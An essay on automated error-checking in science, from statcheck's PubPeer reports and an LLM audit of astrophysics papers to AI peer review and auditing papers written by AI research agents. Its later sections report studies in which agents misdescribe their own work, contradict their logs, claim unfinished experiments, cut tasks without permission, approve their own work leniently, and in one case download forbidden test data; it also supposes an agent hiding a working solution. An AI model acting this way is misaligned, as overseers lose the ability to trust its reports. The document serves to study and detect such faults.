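The German Psychological Society's *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), an executive board statement dated October 20, gives a fuller list of objections to the PubPeer reports. Many researchers worried that Hartgerink had screened their papers without their knowledge, that they could not verify the results, and that they had no chance to comment before the reports appeared. They also found it difficult to get a report removed after a flag turned out to be false. The board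 wanted authors to see the results first and false alarms to be taken down at once. It also said nobody should use statcheck in scientific articles or on PubPeer until its false positive and false negative rates were clear.

That last demand was too broad. Researchers estimating how common errors are can accept some false alarms if they know roughly how many to expect, but a false alarm isn't acceptable in a public report about one person's paper. The board itself saw no harm in authors running statcheck on their own manuscripts before submitting them.

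The program's developers replied on October 25 in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016). They pointed out that the PubPeer posting was Hartgerink's independent project and that authors were free to reply there. They also wrote that scientists are obliged to correct reporting errors even if their tools are imperfect, as all diagnostic tools are. This is true, but it doesn't settle who should check the flags, and Hartgerink had left that work to the authors, who had not asked for it.

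Their better argument was that some of them had already written to authors privately about errors, and this had not led to a single documented correction.

Two days later, Hartgerink (2016) added in his own *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* that PubPeer emailed authors when a report appeared. One group had confirmed in reply to its report that it had misreported the degrees of freedom and made a typing error, and one member called the report a "great service". Hartgerink was also rescanning the papers with a newer version of statcheck and planned to post new reports correcting the false alarms.

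One fault he expected to fix was the misreading of results labelled "t2", which had affected 151 of 50,845 papers. A reader of Retraction Watch had suggested posting reports on 1,000 papers first, then on a batch four times as large, and so on, because each round would reveal new bugs. A random batch of 1,000 papers would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 151. An author's complaint might then have exposed the fault when it had affected only about three papers.

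### Complaints a better program would not fix

The new version of statcheck could address complaints about accuracy but not those about notice or tone, which people would have had even if every flag had been correct. The clearest example is Bishop, who was annoyed by the report on her first paper even though it found no errors and she didn't dispute that.

The two sides also meant different things by "notice". Hartgerink was right that authors received an email, but it came after the report was public, and the board wanted authors to have a chance to respond before the reports were posted. Using PubPeer made matters worse because the site was best known for exposing forged data, so an author with a misprinted p-value could not tell whether the report was a friendly reminder or an accusation.

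The problem with permanent flags is partly one of accuracy, since a flag that can't be removed does most harm when it is false. But a correct flag can also become misleading if it stays unchanged after the author corrects the paper.

The lasting change was that people began to use statcheck before publication. PsychOpen started running it on accepted articles in 2017 and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies. Armin Günther, who works there, said that many of the errors were slips that could easily be prevented. The publisher had noted the anger over the PubPeer reports, and its own use of the program avoided most of the causes, because authors learned of a flag privately, while they could still fix the error without a public correction. People kept arguing about the program's accuracy, and in 2024 Böschen concluded that nobody should use it to look for irregularities.

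### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In a similar case ten years later, a language model did the checking. Casey Handmer, a physicist who founded the fuel company Terraform Industries, announced on X in November 2026 that an audit with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He said that the project had "audited 50,000 for issues" out of about 150,000 indexed papers, and that most of the errors were still uncorrected.

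Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, looked into the audit and found that it had screened 50,269 papers only for superficial signs of trouble, such as paper-mill language, leftover chatbot text, passages shared with other papers, retractions and forgotten "TODO" notes. This screening found very little wrong. All 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers, the 200 most cited and 459 that the project added later.

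The rate of flagged major errors depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing 872 by 50,269 gives fewer than two per 100 papers, while dividing by 659 gives 1.3 per paper. Only the second figure describes what the audit did, and it covers a selection that began with the field's most cited papers. Someone still has to show that the flagged items are errors.

Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few flags on papers he knew. The first on the list was about a 2015 study of how the chemical composition of galaxies changes over time. The study reported that its simulations agreed with observations. Claude objected that the agreement depended on mixing different calibrations, which are formulas for estimating a galaxy's composition from its light. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence,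 so he didn't consider it an error of any size. He said the proposed correction was barely readable and relied heavily on one calibration. Astronomers generally avoid relying on a single calibration because each has known uncertainties. Torrey had no obvious motive to protect the paper, because he co-authored a study that criticised the same claim.

The fourth flag, which Durrett's post also discusses, is of a different kind. It concerns a 2018 paper on simulating exploding stars. An explosion pushes gas in all directions, and the pushes should cancel out so that total momentum stays the same. Claude reported that the method adjusts the push on each neighbouring patch of gas separately, which breaks the exact conservation that the paper claims. Algebra can settle whether separate adjustments break conservation. For example, two equal and opposite pushes no longer cancel if the method doubles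 only one of them. Whether the paper contains an error also depends on which step it claims is exact, and somebody has to read it carefully to find out.

Durrett writes that a lot of the 872 are the AI's errors rather than the astronomers', and that the project ended up using human time to fix AI mistakes. The examples make this plausible but don't show how common it is. Torrey examined only a few of the flags, which he chose because he knew the papers, so we can't use them to estimate an overall error rate for the audit or for astrophysics. Specialists could estimate the precision to within about 10 percentage points by judging a random sample of 100 flags. That would be a modest amount of work compared with the audit, and ideally it would have been done before the announcement.

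The audit's other claim, that most of the errors remain uncorrected, depends on the same missing number, because there is nothing to correct when a flag is wrong.

### How often a flag leads to a correction

José Luis Ortega and Lorena Delgado-Quirós published the largest count in 2023, a study of 17,244 articles with comments on PubPeer. They sorted the comments by the kind of problem alleged and looked for an editorial notice, such as a correction or a retraction. Of the articles they thought deserved a notice, 21.5% had one. The share was higher for newer papers, reaching 34% for those published in 2019.

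Journals can do much better when they investigate the flags themselves. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist known for finding duplicated images, and her colleagues reported in 2018 that 59 of the 960 papers they examined from the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* contained inappropriate duplications. The journal corrected 41 of these papers and retracted 5, together 78% of those flagged, and took no action on the other 13. The researchers concluded that most of the duplications were mistakes made while preparing figures.

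It would be too simple to compare 78% with 21.5% and conclude that most journals don't care. Part of the gap may come from the flags. The share of flags that lead to a correction is roughly

precision × share of real errors that the journal corrects

A low correction rate is weak evidence of negligence unless somebody has also measured how often the flags were right. About 22% of flags lead to a correction if 90% of them are right and journals correct a quarter of the real errors, but also if only 30% are right and journals correct three quarters of the real errors. Bik and her colleagues included people who worked with the journal, and they confirmed each duplication before the journal wrote to anyone. PubPeer comments vary much more in quality.

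Private requests to authors have also had mixed results. The inventors of GRIM received data for nine of 21 articles, while the statcheck developers' letters led to no documented corrections. The mistakes they reported were mostly small, and an author may see little reason to issue a formal correction to change .37 to .38.

How long a correction takes depends on who has to act. The *New England Journal of Medicine* settled ten of Carlisle's 11 flags within a week of contacting the authors. Staff at *Molecular and Cellular Biology* spent an average of six hours of work per paper handling duplicated images after publication, not counting the wait for an answer. In the black plastic case, the first correction came within a few months of publication, but the second took until the following July.

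The US National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* recommends that journals, universities and funders make corrections and retractions more timely, transparent and consistent. Its release was due on November 19, 2026, but somebody noticed that some references gave the wrong first names for authors. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the organisation paused the release, verified every citation and published the report on November 24. It found that the references were to real publications and supported the text.

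Five days is very quick, and it helped that the Academies were correcting their own document and needed nobody else's agreement. Fact-checking and citation verification earlier in the year had both missed the wrong names, which is a warning against relying on checks that people have already done.

### Whether self-appointed checkers are owed an answer

Some institutions doubt that outside critics are owed a reply. *How AI will end science fraud* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the ombudsman of a Max Planck Institute on an exchange between a researcher there and a pseudonymous critic. The ombudsman compared it to the exchange between authors and a journal's referees, except that the critic "has not been appointed by an editor but rather by himself". Fiske expressed the same doubt more harshly with the phrase "self-appointed data police".

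Appointing referees lets an editor choose people who know the subject, limit how many there are, and disregard an unfair one, but it has no bearing on whether a flag is correct. Joe Schwarcz noticed that 7,000 times 60 is 420,000 without being appointed as a referee. If a stranger gives a calculation that anyone can repeat, the journal should repeat it, whatever its editors think of the stranger.

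The harder problem is the number of queries. Fiske reports that more than one scientist had received a request for a different dataset every week for months, and that answering them took a whole semester of research time. A commenter under her column replied that public data would end such requests. That is true, but public data doesn't help with questions about the text. The GPT-5 checker cost 50 cents per paper, so somebody could send queries about 1,000 papers for $500. If each query took its recipient an hour, the queries would take up 1,000 hours of other people's time.

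A duty to answer everything would therefore be unworkable. It makes more sense for the duty to depend on how much work the sender has already done. A confirmed contradiction, with its page number and calculation, deserves an answer from the authors, and from the journal if they don't reply. A list of 40 unverified suspicions from a model deserves much less, because the sender could have checked them first.

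### Checking before publication

Checking a paper before publication avoids many of these conflicts. The author already expects criticism, the flag stays private, and fixing an error only requires editing the manuscript. In a two-month trial, *Molecular and Cellular Biology* screened the images in 83 accepted manuscripts and found problems in 12. Resolving them took staff an average of 30 minutes per problematic paper, compared with six hours after publication.

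In January 2021 the journals of the American Association for Cancer Research began to run provisionally accepted manuscripts through Proofig, a program that searches for duplicated images. By May 2022 they had screened 1,367 manuscripts and contacted authors about 208 of them (15%). Only four of those 208 manuscripts (about 2%) were then withdrawn. An image can appear twice for a good reason, such as two experiments sharing a control, and even an improper duplication is often a mix-up of files. If the association had posted all 208 flags on PubPeer, it would have put many authors under public suspicion over something that a short private exchange could resolve.

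There is evidence that checking papers with statcheck before publication reduces the number of errors in print. Nuijten and Wicherts's *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* compares articles published before and after two psychology journals, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, began using the program in peer review. The researchers matched each journal with a similar one that had not adopted statcheck, and registered their plan in advance. They examined more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 test results. Inconsistencies and decision errors both fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

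The comparison journals matter because errors might have been declining throughout psychology. Suppose, for illustration, that inconsistencies fell from 10% to 4% of results in a journal that used statcheck, and from 10% to 8% in its comparison journal. The general trend would then explain two percentage points of the six-point fall, and the other four would be due to statcheck or some other difference between the journals.

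The study doesn't prove cause, because nobody assigned journals to statcheck at random. Editors who adopt such a program probably care about careful reporting in other ways, and they may have introduced other reforms or attracted more careful authors at around the same time.

A second difficulty is that statcheck was both the treatment and the measuring instrument. If a journal asks authors to remove whatever statcheck flags, the number of flags will fall, even where the flag was a false alarm and the author only reworded a correct result. Errors in tables, which the program often can't read, may have stayed as common as before. Checking a few hundred of the articles by hand would show how much of the decline was real. Still, a typical inconsistency is a simple misprint, and pointing it out to an author before publication probably helps.

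### An AI review for every submission

Whole-paper AI critics have also been used in peer review. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence ran the first full-scale trial in autumn 2025, giving one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. OpenAI donated the computing credit.

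The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then wrote a review, checked its draft for unsupported claims and contradictions with the paper, and revised it. The organisers ran 30% of the papers through the main stages first and inspected the output before continuing, much as the Retraction Watch reader had recommended for statcheck.

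They also took more care over how they presented the reviews. Each one was clearly labeled as AI-written, gave no score or recommendation, and came in addition to at least two human reviews. Authors whose papers reached the second round could respond to the AI review. But the senior committee members who chose those papers could already read the AI reviews, so authors rejected in the first round had no chance to point out a false alarm.

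In a survey, authors and committee members rated individual reviews on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. The table shows the average rating of AI reviews minus that of human reviews, so a negative number means the AI reviews were rated lower.

| Aspect of the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points not previously considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
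| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

People liked the AI reviews for finding more problems than human reviews, but disliked them for being wrong or petty more often. OpenAI's CriticGPT had similar strengths and weaknesses when reviewing code. Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

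Of the survey's 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews, and only 575 of those came from authors. The trial covered nearly 23,000 papers, so the authors who answered may well have had stronger opinions than the rest. Respondents also judged the reviews by impression. Someone who is glad to learn of one real error may forgive three false alarms, as many users of Google's PAT apparently did, and a false alarm that nobody recognises won't lower a rating. Biswas and colleagues show that authors and reviewers will accept clearly labelled AI reviews as an addition to human ones. Experts would have to check a sample of the flags against the papers to find out what share were right.

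### How to report a flag

The first requirement is to confirm a flag before telling anyone about it, and the main obstacle is the number of flags. Going by the statcheck audit, about half of Hartgerink's 50,000 papers would have had an inconsistency. At ten minutes each, checking those 25,000 papers would have taken more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of full-time work. Only about one paper in eight would have had a decision error, and checking those would have taken around 1,000 hours. A project that can't confirm all its flags should start with the ones that could change a conclusion and keep the rest private. It can still publish totals for the whole collection if it also estimates how many flags are wrong.

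Next, the checker should write to the authors privately and show the calculation. For a result like the one-tailed example used earlier for statcheck, the message could be:

> Your article reports "t(28) = 1.80, p < .05". For a two-tailed test, these numbers give a p-value of .08. The reported p-value is right if the test was one-tailed, and it may be right if one of the other numbers is a misprint. Could you tell us which applies? Experts examined 200 of our earlier flags of this kind and found that 30 were wrong. We have not published this query and will wait 30 days for your reply.

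An author can check this in a few minutes. The message doesn't call anything an error, and it includes innocent explanations and how often such flags are wrong. "Inconsistency" is a better word than "error" until somebody knows which number is wrong. An accusation of fraud is a claim about what a person did and intended, so it should never be based on a recalculation. If the evidence suggests misconduct, it should go to the journal or the university, which can ask for the raw data.

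The 30-day deadline is a response to what happened to the statcheck developers' private letters. Without it, an author could keep a real error from becoming public by ignoring the message. After 30 days, the checker can take a confirmed flag to the journal or publish it, along with any reply from the authors. A danger to patients would justify a much shorter wait, as would an error that other people are already acting on, such as a wrong dose in a treatment guideline.

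Checkers also need a way to correct themselves. The German Psychological Society wanted false flags deleted, while Hartgerink planned to post new reports that corrected the old ones. But deleting a flag removes the evidence needed to calculate how often the checker is wrong, and adding a second report leaves the first where a reader may find it without the correction. It would be better to take the false flag off the paper's public page and keep it in a log without the author's name, with the date and the reason it was wrong. The checker can then recalculate its published precision whenever a flag proves false. If a checker announces 872 errors and experts reject 100 of them, it should change the total to 772 where people first read it.

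## Checking research that an AI wrote

An AI agent has no reputation to protect, so a checker who suspects an error in its paper doesn't need to send a tactful private message and wait 30 days for a reply. If a person has also signed the paper, that person deserves the same message and time to reply as any other author. False alarms still do harm, because they can lead someone to discard a sound result or pay to repeat an experiment that was right the first time.

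The checker can also have far better evidence than it would for human research, because software can save every command an agent runs and every result it discards, while human researchers leave some of their work unrecorded. But developers often don't publish those records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Of these, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to check a particular run.

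Fluent writing is a poor guide to the quality of the research. The company Analemma ran a system called FARS for 417 hours, and it produced 166 machine-learning papers at about $1,120 each. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that volunteers reviewed 140 of them and gave average scores, on a four-point scale, of 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. An AI reviewer gave the papers an average overall score of 5.0 out of 10, while the volunteers, who could also inspect the code and logs, gave them 3.2. Yet the AI reviewer put only 2% of the papers at or above the acceptance threshold of 6, and the volunteers put 11% there. The AI reviewer gave most papers a middling score, which is of little use to someone who wants to know which ones to trust.

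### Nine agents and 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tested, among other things, whether they report their own work honestly. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nobody had published these follow-ups, so the agents had no answer to copy. The scientists also set the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 projects with no time limit, and each handed in a paper with its code and logs.

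OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then graded every paper four times against three sets of criteria, called gates. A paper passes the integrity gate if it describes the work truthfully, for example if its numbers match the logs. It passes the completeness gate if the agent delivered everything the task required, and the last gate if it meets the scientist's conditions. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed the integrity gate, one was complete, and none met the scientist's conditions. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity gate, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. The other six agents wrote none of them.

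A paper fails the integrity gate if it misses any one of about 18 criteria. An agent that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get only 15% of its papers through. But this strictness doesn't explain the weaker agents' results. If a paper needed to meet only 90% of the criteria, 31 papers would pass, all still from the same three agents. The other six agents met between 54% and 67% of the criteria on average.

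Among the 114 papers that failed, 90 didn't match their own code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Some failures were small. One paper claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine, which probably changed nothing. Another claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. All 114 papers made at least one untrue statement about the work, but the number with a wrong conclusion could be much lower.

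To test the grading, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticise papers by three of the agents, without telling them which agent had written each paper. The automated grader agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. This supports the finding that no paper met the scientists' conditions. It supports the integrity figure less strongly, because none of the questions were about integrity and because the comparison measures how many of the scientists' criticisms the grader shares, not how many false ones it adds.

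Even if the grader was somewhat harsh, errors are so common in this collection that a critic finding none in a paper is only weak evidence that the paper is sound. A critic that caught 80% of the bad papers and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones would pass about 43 of the 135, and 23 of those would be bad.

### Agents that approve their own work

An obvious remedy is to have the agent check its paper before handing it in, but the agents in this test already did so. Whenever one stopped, the researchers restarted it and asked it to judge whether its work was complete, for up to five rounds.

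Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs by hand to see why this hadn't helped. In 58 of them, the agent had judged its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four variants of a method at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second script to check that every experiment had finished, using the launch script's list of experiments. The check reported 41 out of 41 complete. It could not detect that four planned experiments had never started, because they weren't on that list.

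The agent relied on that check in its later reviews too. Extra rounds of self-review help little when each round starts from the same faulty list. A check against the original plan would have found the gap immediately.

In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote the paper anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed the efficiency target and did worse than the existing one on all three new materials. It made substantial attempts to improve the method, and when they failed, it reported the shortfall and moved on. Reporting a shortfall is much less worrying than making a false claim, and plenty of human researchers would have done the same. In 21 runs, the agent cut the task down without permission, for example by running fewer experiments.

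Giving agents more time doesn't seem to help. The slowest agents were among the worst, and each agent was no more honest in its longer runs than in its shorter ones.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Into the Unknown's developers released the files from every run, so another team could trace where the wrong numbers came from. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper that reports an error of 0.045 for the agent's new method. A search of the agent's files finds 0.0453, which rounds to 0.045, so the number looks genuine. But the entry is labelled "rel_l2_std", where "std" stands for standard deviation, and it belongs to a different run. The agent did compute the number, but the entry doesn't support the paper's claim about the method.

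Other papers credited the new method with a result from the older method it was meant to beat, or presented the result of a single run as the average of three. One reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or misread text. Of the remaining 211 results, the files supported 158 and did not support 53. For 47 of those 53, the number was in the files but belonged to something else. Adjusting for how the sample was chosen lowers this share to about four in five. They conclude that agents' errors mostly come from attaching real numbers to the wrong experiment, and that agents seldom invent numbers.

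I would put less weight on the four in five than they do, because coincidence could produce a similar figure.

An agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. The team took 1,351 reported numbers and added seven to the last digit of each, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. About 87% of these wrong values still matched something in the files. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 had a match, but if an agent had invented all 53, roughly 46 might have matched by luck.

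The evidence for misattribution is stronger when the search skips long lists of raw data, because 48 of the 53 unsupported numbers still have a match, compared with 72% of the altered ones, a rate that would match about 38 of 53. Some of the misattribution is surely real, as the standard deviation in the example suggests, but the true share could be well below four in five. Whatever the true share, a checker has to establish which run a number came from, because searching for the number anywhere in the files accepts between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones.

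### Tracing a number by rule

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this without a language model. It first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. Then it compares the words around the number in the paper with the words in the entry's label and file name, and calculates

score = shared words / √(words in the paper's passage × distinct words in both together)

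Suppose the passage has 12 relevant words and the label has 5. If they share 4 words, there are 13 distinct words in total and the score is 4/√(12 × 13), or 0.32. If they share only 1, the score is 0.07. The program requires at least 0.12.

A wrong number can still score well if it happens to be near a suitable label. The program therefore repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for a reported 0.4583. It certifies the reported number only if none of the alternatives scores as high. With this second test, the program certified 1.3% of deliberately wrong values, down from 18.9%.

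Of the 211 hand-labelled results, the program certified 85 and was right about 78 of them (92%). The team had fixed its rules before labelling anything, which makes the figure more trustworthy, although team members did the labelling themselves.

The program left 126 results uncertified, and the files supported 80 of those. It often missed these because a sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the match, or because a different entry scored higher. As an error flag, "not certified" would have a precision of only 37% in this sample. Statcheck and GRIM prove that something in a report is inconsistent, whereas this program can only confirm that a number has a source, so a person still has to check the results it doesn't certify.

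The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 each passage with the three best-matching entries and asked whether they supported the number. Claude recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. The two work better together. The published counts for 129 results that the team had not used for tuning give this breakdown:

| Program | Claude Opus 5.5 | Results | Supported by the files |
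|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Accepted | 52 | 51 |
| Certified | Rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | Accepted | 50 | 40 |
| Not certified | Rejected | 22 | 3 |

When both checkers approved a number, it was almost always sound, and when neither did, it was usually unsupported. If a person had examined only the 55 results on which the checkers disagreed and judged them all correctly, just 4 of the 129 final verdicts would have been wrong. The counts are small, and Claude saw only the entries that the program selected for it, so a laboratory should expect somewhat worse results on its own papers.

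### A judge that passes twice as many

The program also exposed a weakness in the benchmark's grading. The AI judge had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, while the average paper contained about 147 results. Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on those criteria, but the program could certify 63% of the numbers in Sol's papers and only 14% of those in Opus 5.5's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers correctly and is less careful with the rest. This is a guess, because they read only 14 of its uncertified numbers and some of those were sound.

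GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the most successful contestant, so the team checked for favouritism by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, compared with 6 for GPT-6 Astra. Both judges found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so favouritism probably doesn't explain why those agents came first. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards every developer's agents. The gap was largest for Anthropic's agents, but that could be due to chance.

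Nobody has settled which judge was right about the papers they disagreed on. Asking the same judge again can't settle it, because a judge may repeat its own mistake. Repeated grading does show how easily a strict gate's verdict can change, since one changed answer is enough to reverse the verdict on a whole paper. In a separate test by Lee and colleagues, each judge graded the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times on 87% of the papers and Claude on 69%, even though Claude was more consistent on individual criteria.

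The pass rate of 21 out of 135 therefore depends partly on how strict the judge is. The finding that most of these papers misdescribe the work is more reliable, since only a far more lenient judge would overturn it.

### What only the logs can show

Some faults can't be detected from the paper alone. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a method, each of which is really 70% accurate, and tests them all on the same 1,000 examples. The best version will typically score about 73% by luck. If the paper presents only that version, every number in it is correct and comes from the right run. A reader would need the agent's log to learn about the other 19 versions.

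Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults, including using test scores to choose which result to report. They took five candidate results and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training results had the worst test score. The systems tended to report the candidates with better test scores. This is a mistake because test data are supposed to show how a finished method performs on new material, and they can't do that once they have been used to choose the method.

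In another experiment, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 30% of the validation and test examples, so a valid method should have scored at most about 70%. One run reported 71%. Its code used only part of the data, which the paper didn't mention.

The researchers then asked a language model to detect such faults. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later version of the study with somewhat higher figures, 53.7% and 81.5%. Both research systems date from 2025 and current agents may make different mistakes, but the reason for the gap still applies, since no critic can learn about 19 failed attempts from a paper that omits them.

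### Records that a checker can use

Records help only if a checker can find things in them. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its questions, results and code at every step in a fixed structure. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. An AI auditor then searched for the altered claims. The researchers measured its success with F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

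The auditor scored 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims when it had only the report.

Auditors did less well on the records of two other research systems, and the difference was larger when the auditor was a cheaper model. In one case, an altered report gave the share of stars with a certain measurement as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they consulted pointed to another file for the true figure. In another case, the altered report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. DiscoveryAgent's developers ran this comparison, so it would be good for someone else to repeat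 it.

They also tested whether an AI auditor helps people find errors. Eight reviewers had an hour each to find errors planted in a paper that the system had written. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the full records and an AI auditor they could question. The group with the auditor reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error. The other group reported 21, one of which did.

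The difference is large for such a small experiment, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the auditor rather than the records, because one group had both and the other had neither. The reports that matched no planted error may also have included real mistakes that were already in the paper. One reviewer's session shows why a person should stay involved. The auditor claimed that a number was wrong, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the number.

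In the researchers' own work, an auditor also found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for a protein task, despite an instruction to avoid that data, and identified the round in which this happened. The system had saved its state after every round, so the researchers could return to the last state from before the download, block the download and continue from there. Without those saved states, they might have had to discard the whole project.

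The FARS reviewers had similar access to logs and code, and were instructed to check the papers' claims against them. They recorded an integrity problem in 47 of 282 reviews, affecting 39 of the 140 papers (28%). Sixteen of these reviews described fabricated results, 13 invented citations, and 20 methods or comparisons that didn't match what the system had run. The problems were concentrated in the weakest papers. Reviewers recorded one in 44% of the reviews with the lowest rating, compared with 2% of those with the highest rating given.

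The 72% of FARS papers that escaped a flag do not show that FARS is more honest than the agents in Into the Unknown. The volunteers were looking for serious breaches, while the benchmark failed a paper for any one of about 18 faults. The volunteers may also have missed a lot, since 95 of the 140 papers had at least two reviews but at most eight had flags from more than one reviewer.

FARS already had safeguards that a checker would recommend. Before writing, it linked each main claim to the experiments behind it, and afterwards it compared the numbers in the draft with the result files. These steps may have prevented many errors, but the flagged papers show that a system that traces its own claims still needs an outside check.

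### Work that is missing or badly done

Critics are quickly getting better at finding existing errors, as the rise in recall on Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's benchmark showed. Some mistakes are also found soon after release. For example, OpenAI withdrew three of 722 mathematics manuscripts within a day. Three is a minimum, since it leaves out any mistake that took longer to find.

A perfect error checker would still approve a paper that accurately describes a poor attempt. Lee and colleagues found that 20 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity gate left out something the task required. The remaining paper was complete but did not meet the scientist's conditions. Across all 135 papers, the most common gap was in the required files or records, but 83 papers also missed the scientists' targets.

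The FARS reviewers criticised the experiments in 93% of their reviews, including all 50 that gave the highest rating. The most common complaints were that a paper used too few datasets or that its result might not hold in other settings. This is partly because FARS writes short papers, but Tang and colleagues found that some lacked even the few experiments their central claim needed. A checker that only compared such a paper with its logs could find nothing wrong.

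An agent could also do worse work than it is capable of and not mention it. Suppose it finds a solution that works, drops it, and reports that the task was too hard. If it invents an obstacle to explain the failure, a checker can test that false claim by trying the step that supposedly failed. If it leaves the solution out, the paper may contain nothing false, and a checker would need the log to find out that the solution had existed.

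One unfinished task reveals little, because the task may have been hard. Comparing the agent's results on many tasks of similar difficulty would be more informative. A laboratory that can't run that many tasks can write down the required experiments before the agent starts and count how many it completed at the end. It can also give the same task to an agent from another company and investigate why one got further.

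### An order of work

The first step is to set up the records before the research begins. The software that runs the agent should write the log, so that the agent can't leave anything out, and it should save failed attempts as well as successful ones. Each result needs a label that identifies the experiment, the measure and the run. The numbers in the paper should come directly from these records. This would prevent many of the mix-ups that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, and it makes the rest of the checking much easier. The records should also include the research plan, in a file that the agent can't edit.

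When the paper is finished, a simple program should compare the completed experiments with the plan and trace the numbers to their sources. In a paper with 150 results, a program like the one described above would certify about 35 of them. Those 35 need no further tracing unless a later check contradicts them, though a correctly traced number can still come from a badly designed experiment.

Next, a critic from a different maker should read the paper together with the records. This only partly reduces the risk of shared errors, so the critic's approval shouldn't count as proof. Writers can also adapt to a critic they know, which is a reason to change critics occasionally and keep some checks private. The critic should check all 150 numbers, including the certified ones, and look for faults that tracing can't detect, such as choosing the best of many attempts.

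Whatever remains unverified should go to a person. If the proportions in the table held, the critic would reject about 35 of the 115 uncertified numbers, and most of those numbers would be wrong. Checking them at five minutes each would take about three hours. The other 80 would still include around 16 unsupported numbers, so the person should next check the ones the paper's conclusions depend on, along with any certified number the critic rejected. If the person can't find a number's source either, the agent can rerun the experiment. Until then, the paper should describe the number as untraced rather than wrong, because many untraced numbers turn out to be right.
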